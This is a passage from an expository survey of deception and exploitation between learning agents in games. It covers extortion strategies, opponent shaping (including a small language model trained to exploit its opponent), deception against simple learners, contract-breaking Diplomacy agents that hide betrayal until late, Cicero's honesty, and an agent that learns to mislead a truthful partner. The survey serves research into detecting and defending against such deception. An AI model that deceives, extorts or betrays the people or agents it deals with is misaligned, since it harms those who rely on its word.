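If a type fails either test, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. The receiver plays as before while at least one type remains. Once none remain, it concludes that its opponent is outside its model and switches to a fixed policy. In the ultimatum game, this policy is a "grim trigger", in which the receiver refuses every later offer even though this costs it money too. The threat works because a deeper player can simulate the receiver and predict the punishment. The receiver makes the same kind of commitment as a Stackelberg leader, but here the commitment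 protects the player who would otherwise be exploited.

Alon and colleagues assume the deceiver knows exactly how the mechanism works. Level 1 senders still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers and give away more to stay within the limits. With δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40 percent.

A lower ratio does not mean the receiver is better off, because both players lose when the receiver starts refusing everything. Without the mechanism, the receiver got about 0.1 per round. Against the sender with the 0.1 threshold, most settings improved on this and the best doubled it, but some cut the receiver's reward by more than half. Against the sender with the 0.5 threshold, the receiver did better than 0.1 only when both parameters were at their lowest value, 0.1. At other settings, the sender soon triggered the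 punishment and both players earned little. The mechanism therefore deters this sender but does little to raise the receiver's reward in the game itself.

The second test game is zero-sum. Chance selects one of two payoff tables, and the row player may know which one. Neither player sees any payoffs until the end of the 12 rounds. The numbers are the row player's gains, which the column player loses:

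| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1, Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Game 1, Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| **Game 2, Top** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Game 2, Bottom** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A simple row player who knows that it is in Game 1 plays Top, which has the higher average payoff. A level 0 column player recognises this and plays Middle, so neither side gains anything. A level 1 row player opens with Bottom, as if it were in Game 2. The level 0 column player then chooses Left, expecting to lose nothing, and loses 4. The average gap between the players' rewards was 7 points. But a level 2 column player recognises the bluff and plays Right, and the row player loses 2. The row player cannot model such an opponent, so it treats the opponent's moves as noise.

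Here Alon and colleagues gave the mechanism to the bluffing row player. Because the payoffs are hidden, it can check only whether the column player's moves are typical, which in this game means comparing how often the column player makes each move with how often a level 0 player would. After detecting a mismatch, it switches to minimax play, choosing the row with the best worst case. In Game 1 that is Top, the honest move. The column player responds with Middle, and both players get 0. The row player no longer loses 2 per round, but it has given up bluffing.

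The mechanism's main weakness is false alarms. With both parameters at 0.1, the receiver in the ultimatum game wrongly rejected a genuinely random sender in somewhat under half of games, and with strict settings it did so almost every time. Even at lenient settings, its average reward from a random sender fell from about 0.5 per round to about 0.4.

These errors follow from the design. At any one check, a truly random sender has about a one in five chance of falling outside the middle 80 percent of simulated rewards. With ω = 0.3, the receiver accepts only the middle 40 percent, so the chance of falling outside rises to three in five. The receiver checks every round and never readmits a type it has ruled out, so the errors build up. Alon and colleagues call the mechanism "overly aggressive" and suggest replacing the yes-or-no test with a measure of how well each type fits.

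The mechanism also treats every mismatch as a sign that the opponent reasons more deeply, so a receiver with a slightly wrong model of honest senders would punish them too. A deceiver could escape detection by imitating an honest type perfectly, but it would then have to treat the receiver as well as that type does, leaving it little to gain.

### When the sceptic meets an honest player

A receiver can also defend itself by reasoning more deeply. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, tested a level 2 receiver in a similar ultimatum game. Some receivers had an acceptance threshold of 0.35, while others would accept any offer. Against a level 1 sender, the level 2 receiver recognised the false randomness and responded with its own deception. A receiver with no threshold refused low offers as if its threshold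 were 0.35, and the sender with the 0.5 threshold raised its offers. The sender still earned more than the receiver overall, but its lead was smaller than against a level 0 receiver.

The same receiver did badly against simple threshold senders, which were not trying to deceive anyone. It expected a strategic sender to begin with a fairly generous offer, so when a simple sender opened with almost nothing, it concluded that the sender was random. It then accepted most of the low offers, since refusing a random sender is pointless. Each acceptance gave the simple sender a reason to keep its offers low. A few refusals would have raised the offers and exposed the mistake, but the receiver's false belief kept it from trying them.

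The sceptical receiver was also slower to recognise a sender that really was random. It took an average of 5 rounds, compared with 2 for a level 0 receiver, because it first had to rule out that the sender was pretending.

Alon and colleagues propose this as a model of paranoia, in which a person sees calculated malice in innocent behaviour. Their evidence comes from simulations, not patients. The losses also depend on a strict rule that each player assumes the other is exactly one level below. A level 2 receiver knows enough to exploit a simple sender, but never considers that it might be facing one. The 2026 paper suggests letting players consider every level below their own. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that an agent should decide whether to model another mind, and how deeply, before reasoning about what that mind contains.

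### The cost of going deeper

Each extra level multiplies the work. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi calculate that a player who considers M possible models at every level must solve on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs to plan at depth l. With five models per level, that is 25 problems at depth two and 3,125 at depth five. Solving even one POMDP is PSPACE-hard when the number of steps is limited, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. When the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can solve every case.

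Researchers therefore use approximations. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) replaces exact calculation with random samples, and Alon and his colleagues used a sampling method to plan for the players that reason more deeply in the ultimatum game. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) assumes that the other player sees the full state, so the time needed to predict that player grows only in proportion to the depth of reasoning. But a player that sees the full state has no false beliefs about it, so this simplification leaves out much of what a deceiver would want to exploit.

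The extra depth may not help much anyway. In the fruit game, going from level −1 to level 1 gave the buyer a profitable new trick, but going from level 1 to level 3 gained it very little because the sceptical seller left so little room for deception. Alon and colleagues suggest that the benefits of deeper reasoning level off in games like this one, but they tested only one small game.

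## Exploiting an opponent that learns

Alon's buyers and senders gain by exploiting another player's beliefs. A player can also exploit how another player learns, without modelling its beliefs. If a player does more of whatever was recently rewarded, anyone who controls those rewards can steer its behaviour.

### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a way to do this in one of the most thoroughly studied games in the field. In their version, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The players meet for many rounds. The extortioner, X, remembers only the last round, and the result of that round sets its probability of cooperating in the next. Press and Dyson proved that X can choose these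 probabilities so that the two average scores obey

s_X − 1 = χ(s_Y − 1)

whatever the other player, Y, does. The 1 is the payoff from mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor. With χ = 3, X gains three times as much as Y over what both would get by defecting. This strategy enforces that factor:

| Last round | X's chance of cooperating next | Change from what X just did | X's gain over 1, minus 3 × Y's gain over 1 |
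|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only X cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only Y cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column gives the change in X's cooperation, with cooperating counted as 1 and defecting as 0. In every row it is 1/26 of the last column. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because X's rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall forever. The last column must therefore average zero too, so X's gain is three times Y's. This holds whatever strategy Y uses, and Press and Dyson show that a longer memory would not help Y.

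Y can still influence the total payoff. If Y always defects, X soon does too, and both get 1. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. Y then averages 3 × 7/11 = 1.91, and X averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 3.73. Y therefore does best by cooperating fully, even though X takes most of the benefit. Press and Dyson simulated learners that kept making small changes to their strategy in a direction that raised their own score. Against an extortion factor of 5, all of them ended up cooperating fully, which gave X 3.94 and the learner 1.59. Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens.

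Y can resist only by refusing to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores, in the hope that X will relent. Refusing is pointless if X has fixed its strategy and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch". X's power comes from commitment, like a Stackelberg leader's. It involves no deception, since Y would still do best by cooperating even after reading the table above.

Extortioners do badly against each other, since two of them end up defecting for ever. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) shows that natural selection replaces them with "generous" strategies except in very small populations. A generous player also forces a fixed relation between the two players' scores, but its partner never scores less than it does.

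### People facing an extortioner

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds each against one of four programs, two extortionate and two generous. The students did not know they were playing a program. The extortioners outscored the people they played but earned about 19 to 21 cents per round, compared with about 24 for the generous programs. People cooperated with extortioners in 34 percent of rounds and with generous programs in 68 percent, although both kinds offered similar financial incentives to cooperate. When people cooperated 10 percent less with the stronger extortioner, it lost 2.9 cents per round and they lost 1.1 cents. Hilbe and colleagues regard withholding cooperation in this way as a form of costly punishment.

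Two other explanations were possible. Sixty rounds may be too few to work out a random strategy, and people may resent unfairness less in a machine. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) tested both with 256 students. Extortion earned more than generosity only when the game lasted 500 rounds and the students knew that they faced a computer. Under those conditions, the extortioner averaged 2.94 per round and the generous program 2.26. People cooperated with this extortioner in 56 percent of the first 100 rounds and 76 percent of the last 100. It still averaged slightly less than the 3 per round that both players get from mutual cooperation, and exceeded 3 only late in the game. Extortion seems to work on people when they treat the extortioner as part of the environment, as simple learning algorithms treat every opponent.

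People also try extortion. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation collapse. Having more power than the partner helps. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 13 of the 29 players who could have a partner replaced became extortioners. They earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who did not extort, while their partners earned 16.1. Outside rewards can also help. The extortioners in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* earned less from the game than generous players, and came out ahead only because of a €10 bonus for outcompeting a partner.

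### Steering the other player's next update

Press and Dyson found their strategies by algebra. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a learning rule that lets an agent discover how to steer another learner. LOLA was the first method of opponent shaping, which means choosing actions for their effect on how another agent learns.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total rewards. An ordinary policy-gradient learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁ and treats θ₂ as fixed. Foerster and colleagues call this a naive learner. A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is about to take a naive learning step of its own:

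Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂

Here η is the size of the step. The LOLA agent tries to maximise its reward after that step, which for a small step is approximately:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁ + Δθ₂ × ∂V₁/∂θ₂

It then asks how this quantity changes with θ₁. In the second term, Foerster and colleagues count only the effect of θ₁ on Δθ₂. With δ as the agent's own step size, the rule becomes:

change in θ₁ = δ [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂]

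The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The extra term is the product of how much the agent gains when its opponent's policy changes and how much the agent can influence the direction of that change.

In a made-up game, a partner does the agent a favour with probability y, which lowers the partner's reward by 1 and raises the agent's by 3. The agent returns the favour on the same terms with probability x. The expected rewards are V₁ = y(3 − x) for the agent and V₂ = y(3x − 1) for the partner. When x and y are both 0.5, the agent's ordinary gradient is −y = −0.5, because returning favours lowers its own reward. A naive learner would therefore return fewer. LOLA adds a term for how returning favours leads the partner to do more of them, which with η = 0.1 is 0.1 × (3 − 0.5) × 3 = 0.75. The total is +0.25, so the LOLA agent returns more favours.

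If both players in this game are naive learners, the agent stops returning favours, the partner stops doing them, and both end up with nothing. If a LOLA agent plays a naive partner, the only point where neither would change its policy is x = 1/3 and y = 0.8, which gives the agent about 2.13 per round and the partner zero. Much like an extortioner, the agent returns just enough favours to keep the partner doing them.

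Two LOLA agents mostly cooperate with each other, even though each is rewarded only for its own score. Foerster and colleagues tested them in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that pays −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly learned tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. LOLA agents also outscored naive learners and had the highest average score in a tournament against a range of learning algorithms.

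LOLA looks only one update ahead, and it must know or guess how the other agent learns. It also assumes that the other agent is naive, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting to being shaped. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) revised LOLA so that it no longer depends on how the agents' policies are parameterised. According to *Best Response Shaping* (2024), agents using the revised version in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game learn to cooperate without leaving themselves open to exploitation.

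### Learning to shape by trial and error

An agent can also learn to shape others without a formula for how they learn. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi et al., 2022) treats a series of games as one larger game. The shaper plays an episode, the opponent updates its policy, and they play again. The shaper's reward is the total over the series, so ordinary reinforcement learning can teach it to give up early reward if this makes the opponent more useful later. The original version had one part to play the game and another to choose that part's policy. A later method, SHAPER, combines them in a single network whose memory carries over between episodes.

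Lu and colleagues found that when both players shaped each other in this way, they reached socially optimal outcomes. However, *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) found that every shaping method it tested became extortionate against naive learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In matching pennies, SHAPER won 0.9 per round out of a possible 1, although an opponent that chose at random would have held it to zero. In the coin game, some shapers used a cruder method, hindering a newly initialised opponent's training by picking up all the coins before it could reach them.

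Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, applied the idea to a small language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. The shaper received the last round's moves and a running count of all earlier results, written as text. Its opponent updated after every 20 rounds, and the shaper only after five such episodes. These were the average rewards per round after training:

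| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

A victim of Press and Dyson's extortioner gains something by cooperating. The shaper's victim in the Prisoner's Dilemma does much worse, and could have scored at least 1 per round by always defecting. The shaper cooperated often enough at first to keep its opponent cooperating, then slowly withdrew its cooperation. Because Garcia Segura and colleagues measured the scores after training, the results don't show whether the victim would eventually have recovered. An ordinary learner that received a summary of the current episode could not exploit its opponent in the same way, so the shaper's extra information does not explain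 its success.

The Stag Hunt result was good for both players because the shaper gets its best outcome only if its opponent also hunts stag. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the shaper's rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome. Its opponent's average reward then rose from 1.00 to 2.86. A lone shaper therefore leads a naive learner to whatever outcome rewards the shaper most, and whether the learner benefits depends on the game's rewards.

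Some researchers build reciprocity into the learning rule instead. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) introduced a method that changes the advantage, the number that tells an actor-critic agent whether to make an action more likely. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the rule, which for two players is:

new advantage = own advantage + βγ × (own past advantages, discounted and added up) × other's advantage

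Suppose an action has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for its partner, and βγ is 0.5. If the agent's past advantages add up to +2, the new advantage is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, and the agent learns to take the action. If they add up to −2, the new advantage is −4, and it learns not to. The rule adds one such term for each additional player.

### The deception bonus

Ahmadi and colleagues use the deception bonus to measure how much a player can gain by misleading a learner. It is the payoff from the best possible sequence of moves minus the payoff from the best strategy the player could announce in advance, which is the strategy a Stackelberg leader would choose.

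Their opponent learns by counting. Before each round it adds up what each of its actions would have earned against all the player's past moves, then picks the action with the highest total. If several are tied, it takes the leftmost. This is a sensible rule if the player's moves are random draws from a fixed distribution. In one of their games, the player chooses a or b and the opponent chooses A, B or C. The player's payoff comes first:

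| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, tiny |
| **b** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, tiny |

The tiny payoff is positive but matters only when A and B are tied. If the player announces that it will favour a, the opponent plays A and the player loses on average. Favouring b fails in the same way. The player does best by announcing that it will play a and b equally often, because the opponent then chooses C and the player gets 0.

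Now suppose that the player announces nothing and plays b, a, b, a and so on:

| Round | Player's past moves | Opponent's totals for A, B, C | Opponent plays | Player plays | Player gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0, 0, 0 | A | b | 1 |
| 2 | One b | −1, 1, tiny | B | a | 1 |
| 3 | One b, one a | 0, 0, tiny | C | b | 0 |
| 4 | Two b, one a | −1, 1, tiny | B | a | 1 |

The last two rows then repeat. Over 100 rounds the player gets 1 in the first round and 1 in each of the 50 even-numbered rounds, for a total of 51. No other sequence earns more, so the deception bonus is 51.

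The opponent does hold a false belief. Before round 2, for example, it expects another b. But the player is also exploiting a very simple learner that ignores the order of moves. An opponent that noticed the alternation could win every round from then on.

Some games have no bonus. In one of Ahmadi and colleagues' examples, one of the opponent's actions always gives it a higher reward than the other, so the player's past moves cannot influence its choice. The same is true in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a learner that only counts moves will always defect because defecting gives a higher reward against any record of past play. Extortion requires an opponent that can learn that its own cooperation makes X more cooperative.

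In other games the player has to give up reward first. Ahmadi and colleagues describe one where b is the better reply to any move the opponent makes, and always playing b earns 1 per round. If the player alternates a and b, it gets nothing for each a but lures the opponent into a reply that lets b earn a large prize. With a prize of 10, alternating earns an average of 5 per round.

### Finding the best sequence

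A player with two actions has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences over 100 rounds. It does not have to try them all, because the opponent's reply depends only on the counts. Ahmadi and colleagues fill in a table with the best total, V(m, n), that the player can have after m plays of a and n plays of b. It is the larger of two numbers:

- V(m − 1, n) plus the payoff from playing a against the opponent's reply to those earlier counts
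- V(m, n − 1) plus the payoff from playing b against the opponent's reply to those earlier counts

The table has only about 5,000 entries for 100 rounds. With ten actions instead of two, it would have almost 50 trillion. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that, even in zero-sum games, finding a sequence that guarantees any fixed fraction of the best possible payoff is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. They also construct a game with just five actions for the player in which the deception cannot benefit the player before round 12,901. These are worst-case results, and many small games are easy to solve. If the opponent remembers only recent moves, another of their algorithms guarantees at least half of the best payoff.

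In randomly generated games with payoffs between −1 and 1, with 500 trials for each setting, the average bonus stayed low when the players' interests could overlap and was much larger when the game was zero-sum. In both kinds of game it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. In zero-sum games it also increased with the number of actions, probably because a player with more options is more likely to have a very profitable reply to a move it can predict. All these figures are for the simple counting opponent, so they are a poor guide to how much a player could gain against a better learner.

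### Learning rules that limit the gain

The counting opponent would lose much less in the 100-round game if it used regret matching, the method that poker programs use to find their bluffing frequencies. Regret matching guarantees that, over a long game, a learner does almost as well on average as it would have done with its best single action. Playing C every time never loses, so the opponent's average loss would shrink towards zero, and so would the player's average gain.

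This protection is weaker in games that are not zero-sum. Ahmadi and colleagues cite a result by Deng, Schneider and Sivan that a player can earn more against some low-regret learners than it would from the best strategy it could announce. These learners have more than two actions and rarely choose one that would have done clearly worse than another so far. Mansour and colleagues later characterised the learning rules that hold a player to the Stackelberg payoff, so that it gains nothing extra from deception.

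One way to achieve this is to keep "swap regret" low. For each of its actions, the learner checks whether another would have been better in the rounds when it chose that action. In the 100-round game, the opponent would find that A would have done better every time it played B. The cap still leaves a player whatever it can gain by openly committing to a strategy.

### Interfering with another learner's experiments

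A learner can also go wrong when its opponent reacts to its experiments. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* studies players who each choose a quantity and observe only their own resulting cost. To find out which way to move, each player adds a small random nudge to its choice and observes how its cost changes. This works because the players' nudges are normally unrelated, so the effects of the other player's nudges average out.

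In a simple example, two firms sell the same product. Each chooses how much to produce, and the price is 6 minus their total output. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 2 and earns 2 × (6 − 4) = 4. If the first firm tries 2.1 or 1.9, it earns 3.99, so it stays at 2.

Now suppose that the second firm can see each nudge in time to copy half of it. When the first firm tries 2.1, the second produces 2.05, and the first earns 2.1 × 1.85 = 3.885. When the first tries 1.9, the second produces 1.95, and the first earns 1.9 × 2.15 = 4.085. Both measurements are accurate, but the first firm wrongly concludes that it is producing too much. Its estimate of how profit changes with output is now:

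estimated slope = ∂(profit₁)/∂x₁ + cΓ × ∂(profit₁)/∂x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the firms' outputs, c is how strongly the deceiver copies the nudges (0.5 in this example), and Γ is how closely the leaked signal follows them (here 1). The first term is the true slope, and the second does not shrink as the nudges get smaller. The firms settle at outputs of 1.5 and 2.25, where the first firm's estimated slope and the second firm's true slope are both zero. The victim's profit falls from 4 to about 3.4, while the deceiver's rises to about 5.1. A Stackelberg leader in this market could earn only 4.5, so the deceiver earns more than it could through any open commitment.

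*The Deceptive Bandit Problem* proves that, in a class of games with a single equilibrium, learning still converges to a neighbourhood of the shifted point. The deceiver doesn't need a perfect view of the nudges. In a simulation with two shared resources, it received a noisy signal in 75 percent of rounds and still reduced its long-run cost by about 1.15.

The deceiver can profit only if each player's choice affects the other's cost. It must also receive the signal before it moves in the same round. The victim can defend itself by randomly reversing its nudge after the leak or by drawing a new one. A one-round delay in the signal also defeats the attack. In the simulations, all three measures brought learning back to the ordinary equilibrium.

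### Gifts that mislead

The warning by Chelărescu about agents that reward one another concerns designs in which agent j's reward is:

r_j = reward from the environment + gifts from the other agents

These gifts have helped groups avoid exhausting a shared resource, but an agent that learns from them relies on the giver's judgement.

Suppose an agent can pick an apple for a reward of 1, or leave it and receive a gift of 1.2 from a rival. It will learn to leave the apple. If gifts are not deducted from the rival's own reward, the rival gains the apple's full reward and can repeat the trick indefinitely. If they are deducted, the rival loses 0.2 on each apple. Chelărescu reports that Lupu and Precup got their best results when they subtracted gifts from the giver's reward, although they were trying to encourage cooperation, not to prevent deception. A rival could still come out ahead under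 this rule if a few early gifts kept others from ever exploring a rich area.

Whether the agent has been deceived depends partly on what the gifts are worth. An agent that can use a gift as it would an apple has made a good trade. But if the designer cares only about apples, the agent has learned from the gifts to do its job badly.

Chelărescu's warning is based on thought experiments and on risks that the designers of such systems had noted themselves, not on measured cases of agents misusing gifts. He suggests that agents should be able to refuse gifts from a giver with a bad reputation, or punish anyone who gains an unfair advantage. To punish, agents would have to tell a deceiver from an agent that is simply doing well. A malicious agent could also get around the reputation check by building up a good reputation first.

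## Hidden roles, alliances and betrayal in games of many players

An extortioner or an opponent shaper deals with one opponent at a time. With three players, any two can ally against the third, and either can later desert the alliance. In some games the teams are also secret, so players have to work out who their allies are before they can help them.

### Why an alliance is a dilemma

The players in a two-player zero-sum game have no reason to cooperate, but with three players, two can both gain at the third's expense. Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, showed that the potential allies often face a social dilemma, in which both do better if both cooperate but each has a reason not to.

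One of their examples is Odd One Out. Three players each choose 0 or 1, and a player whose choice differs from both of the others' wins the whole prize of 1. If all three choose the same number, they share it. Suppose one player stubbornly chooses 0 every time. The other two, Ines and Jon, then face this game, with Ines's payoff first:

| | Jon plays 0 | Jon plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ines plays 0** | 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 1 |
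| **Ines plays 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

If both play 1, the stubborn player is the odd one out and takes everything. Yet Ines never does worse by playing 1. She wins 1 instead of 1/3 when Jon plays 0, and gets nothing either way when he plays 1. The same goes for Jon, so two agents that each follow their own reward drift towards playing 1 and end up with nothing. They could have averaged 3/8 each by both playing 0 three-quarters of the time, or 1/2 each by taking turns to be the odd one out.

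Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 three-player games at random and found that a stubborn player could create such a dilemma in 54 percent of them. Players sometimes choose not to cooperate out of greed, as here, and sometimes out of fear of being the only one who sticks to the plan.

They then tested learning agents in a longer game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips and on each turn must either give one to another player or throw one away. Whoever holds the most chips at the end wins 1, and players who tie share it. If everyone throws chips away, all three tie and get 1/3. Two players who swapped chips would get 1/2 each, but each would do better by accepting chips and giving none. Three actor-critic agents soon stopped giving and did not develop reciprocity on their own. When a program that copied the first agent's moves replaced the second agent, the first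 learned to give, because it could count on getting a chip back.

Contracts solved the problem by letting every player, on each turn, name a partner, an action it wanted from that partner and an action it promised in return. If two offers matched, both players had to comply. Two agents with this ability reliably shared the win, leaving nothing for a third agent that lacked it.

In a softer version, agents could break contracts, but an agent that did not fulfil its contract within six steps lost 1 point of reward. Early in training, agents act at random and break most of their contracts, so they would have learned never to sign any. Hughes and colleagues therefore sometimes forced agents to offer random contracts during training. The agents first signed contracts to throw chips away, and later contracts to swap them. They gave away fewer chips than under binding contracts, probably because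 partners sometimes broke the contracts.

### Agreements that agents can break

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Before each turn they negotiate in private, and then all move at once. One player's unit can support another's, so allies advance faster than players who act alone, but the rules do not enforce the promises players make.

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) adds negotiation to agents that already played well without communicating. Two players can agree only to keep the peace for the coming turn under one protocol, and on their exact moves under the other. An agent judges a possible contract by simulating the next turn and estimating each side's chance of winning afterwards. It compares contracts using the Nash bargaining rule that Clempner and Trejo also used, under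 which the best deal has the largest product of the two sides' gains.

Suppose both players have a 10 percent chance of winning without a deal. A contract that raises these chances to 16 and 11 percent scores 6 × 1 = 6, while one that raises both to 13 percent scores 3 × 3 = 9, so the agents prefer the second. With binding contracts, negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents when they agreed on exact moves, and up to 1.56 times as often when they could only agree on peace.

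Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their contracts. A "Conditional Deviator" signs a contract, assumes that its partner will honour it, and looks for its best move against that partner, whether or not the contract allows it. These agents won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

The researchers tried two defences. "Binary Negotiators" refuse all further dealings with a player that has cheated them. "Sanctioning Agents" also set out to harm it, by choosing the move with the highest

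own chance of winning − α × cheat's chance of winning

With α = 1, a move that leaves the agent at 18 percent and the cheat at 10 percent scores 8, while a move that leaves them at 20 and 25 percent scores −5, so the agent chooses the first. When most players punished cheats in this way, Conditional Deviators won less often than the players they cheated.

A more patient agent, the "Learned Deviator", did better. It keeps every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate. Kramár and colleagues tuned both thresholds against six Sanctioning Agents. The best version kept 99.7 to 99.8 percent of its contracts and won only 1 to 2 percent more often than the Sanctioning Agents. When it did break a contract, it waited on average until turn 82 of about 101 under the peace protocol, and it won 53 percent of those games. Human players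 are also known to save betrayals until late in the game.

An observer who sampled this agent's promises would find almost none broken, even though the agent had a rule for breaking them from the first turn. The designers wrote that rule, so the experiment shows when betrayal benefits an agent but does not show that agents learn to betray on their own. The punishers' behaviour is also slightly unstable, because punishing lowers their own chance of winning and a punisher that kept learning might stop.

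### Cicero's design for honesty

Meta's agent Cicero negotiated in ordinary English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, combined a language model, which writes the messages, with a planner that chooses the moves. The planner predicts what each player will do from what people usually do after such a conversation and from what would pay. The predicted probability of an action a is proportional to

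τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

Here τ(a) comes from a network that imitates people, Q(a) is the action's expected value to the player, and a larger λ gives more weight to human habit. Suppose that people in Russia's position keep a certain promise 80 percent of the time, and that keeping it is worth 0.3 to Russia and breaking it 0.4. The predicted chance of betrayal is about 40 percent with λ = 0.1 and about 97 percent with λ = 0.02. Cicero predicts a higher chance of a broken promise when the player would gain from breaking it, but does not try to classify messages as lies.

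The planner also gives the language model an "intent", the moves Cicero plans for itself and those it aims to get from its partner, and the model writes a message to match. To train it to do this, Bakhtin and colleagues labelled millions of messages from human games with the moves they implied. They produced the labels with a second model, trained only on exchanges in which the players seemed truthful. In a test on 126 game situations, experts judged 93 percent of the messages consistent with Cicero's plan, before any filtering. A language model that was given neither the plan nor the state of the board scored 76 percent.

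This design matches Cicero's messages to its current plan, but Cicero can still abandon a plan it has announced. It recalculates its plan after every message it sends or receives, and gives the conversation only a little weight when it finally moves. It can therefore promise support that it plans to give, then change its plan and attack. One filter blocks messages that would lower its expected score, such as a warning to a neighbour about a coming attack. Another blocks messages that contradict the plan, but it caught only 65 percent of them in a test.

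Cicero played 40 games in an online league against people who did not know they were playing a program. It averaged 25.8 percent of the available score, while its opponents averaged 12.4 percent. Bakhtin and colleagues describe its dialogue as "largely honest and helpful".

### Was Cicero honest in play?

The Washington Post called Cicero "adept at negotiation and trickery". Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested such claims in 24 new games, each with two to four people who knew that a program was playing. Cicero won 20. The people marked every message they received as true or false, and thought 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1 percent of other people's.

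Their suspicions are poor evidence, because they were bad at spotting lies. They admitted to 45 lies to one another, and the recipients caught five. Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore also wrote a program that extracts promised moves from messages and compares them with the moves actually made:

| Sender and receiver | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 0.76% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% |
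| Person to person | 1.5% |

By this measure, Cicero was more reliable than the people. But only about half of the cases the program flagged were real, and it missed more than a quarter of the real ones. The program also cannot detect a false offer of a long-term alliance, because such an offer names no move. The comparison is too rough to show how much more honest Cicero was, but it does not support the idea that Cicero won by lying more than people do.

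The rest of the evidence suggests that Cicero's success came from its tactics. Its suggestions changed people's planned moves 10.9 percent of the time, while people's suggestions to each other did so 21.1 percent of the time. In games among copies of Cicero, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres, the territories that decide the game. The best form of communication added 0.2, which could easily have been chance.

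The dispute is partly over what counts as dishonest. If a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, Cicero's design prevents most lies. But if Cicero makes a promise and then changes its plans, a player who relied on that promise and lost a province has still been betrayed. The program for detecting broken commitments counts this as deception, regardless of what Cicero planned when it made the promise.

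### Misdirecting an honest partner

Kramár and colleagues hand-coded the betrayals in their experiment, whereas an agent in *A Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Environment for Detecting and Penalizing Betrayal* (Pittaras, 2022) learns betrayal from reward. Two agents each search a small world of their own for food, but each can see only the other's world, so they depend on each other for directions. Food that an agent fails to find may turn up in its partner's world in the next round, so the learner gains by sending its partner to an empty square. But it also has a reason not to starve its partner, because hunger garbles an agent's messages and would make the partner's directions useless.

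The partner in the experiment always told the truth. Over 100,000 steps of training, the learner misled it more and more often, and earned more than the partner did. The setting favoured betrayal because the partner could neither stop listening nor retaliate.

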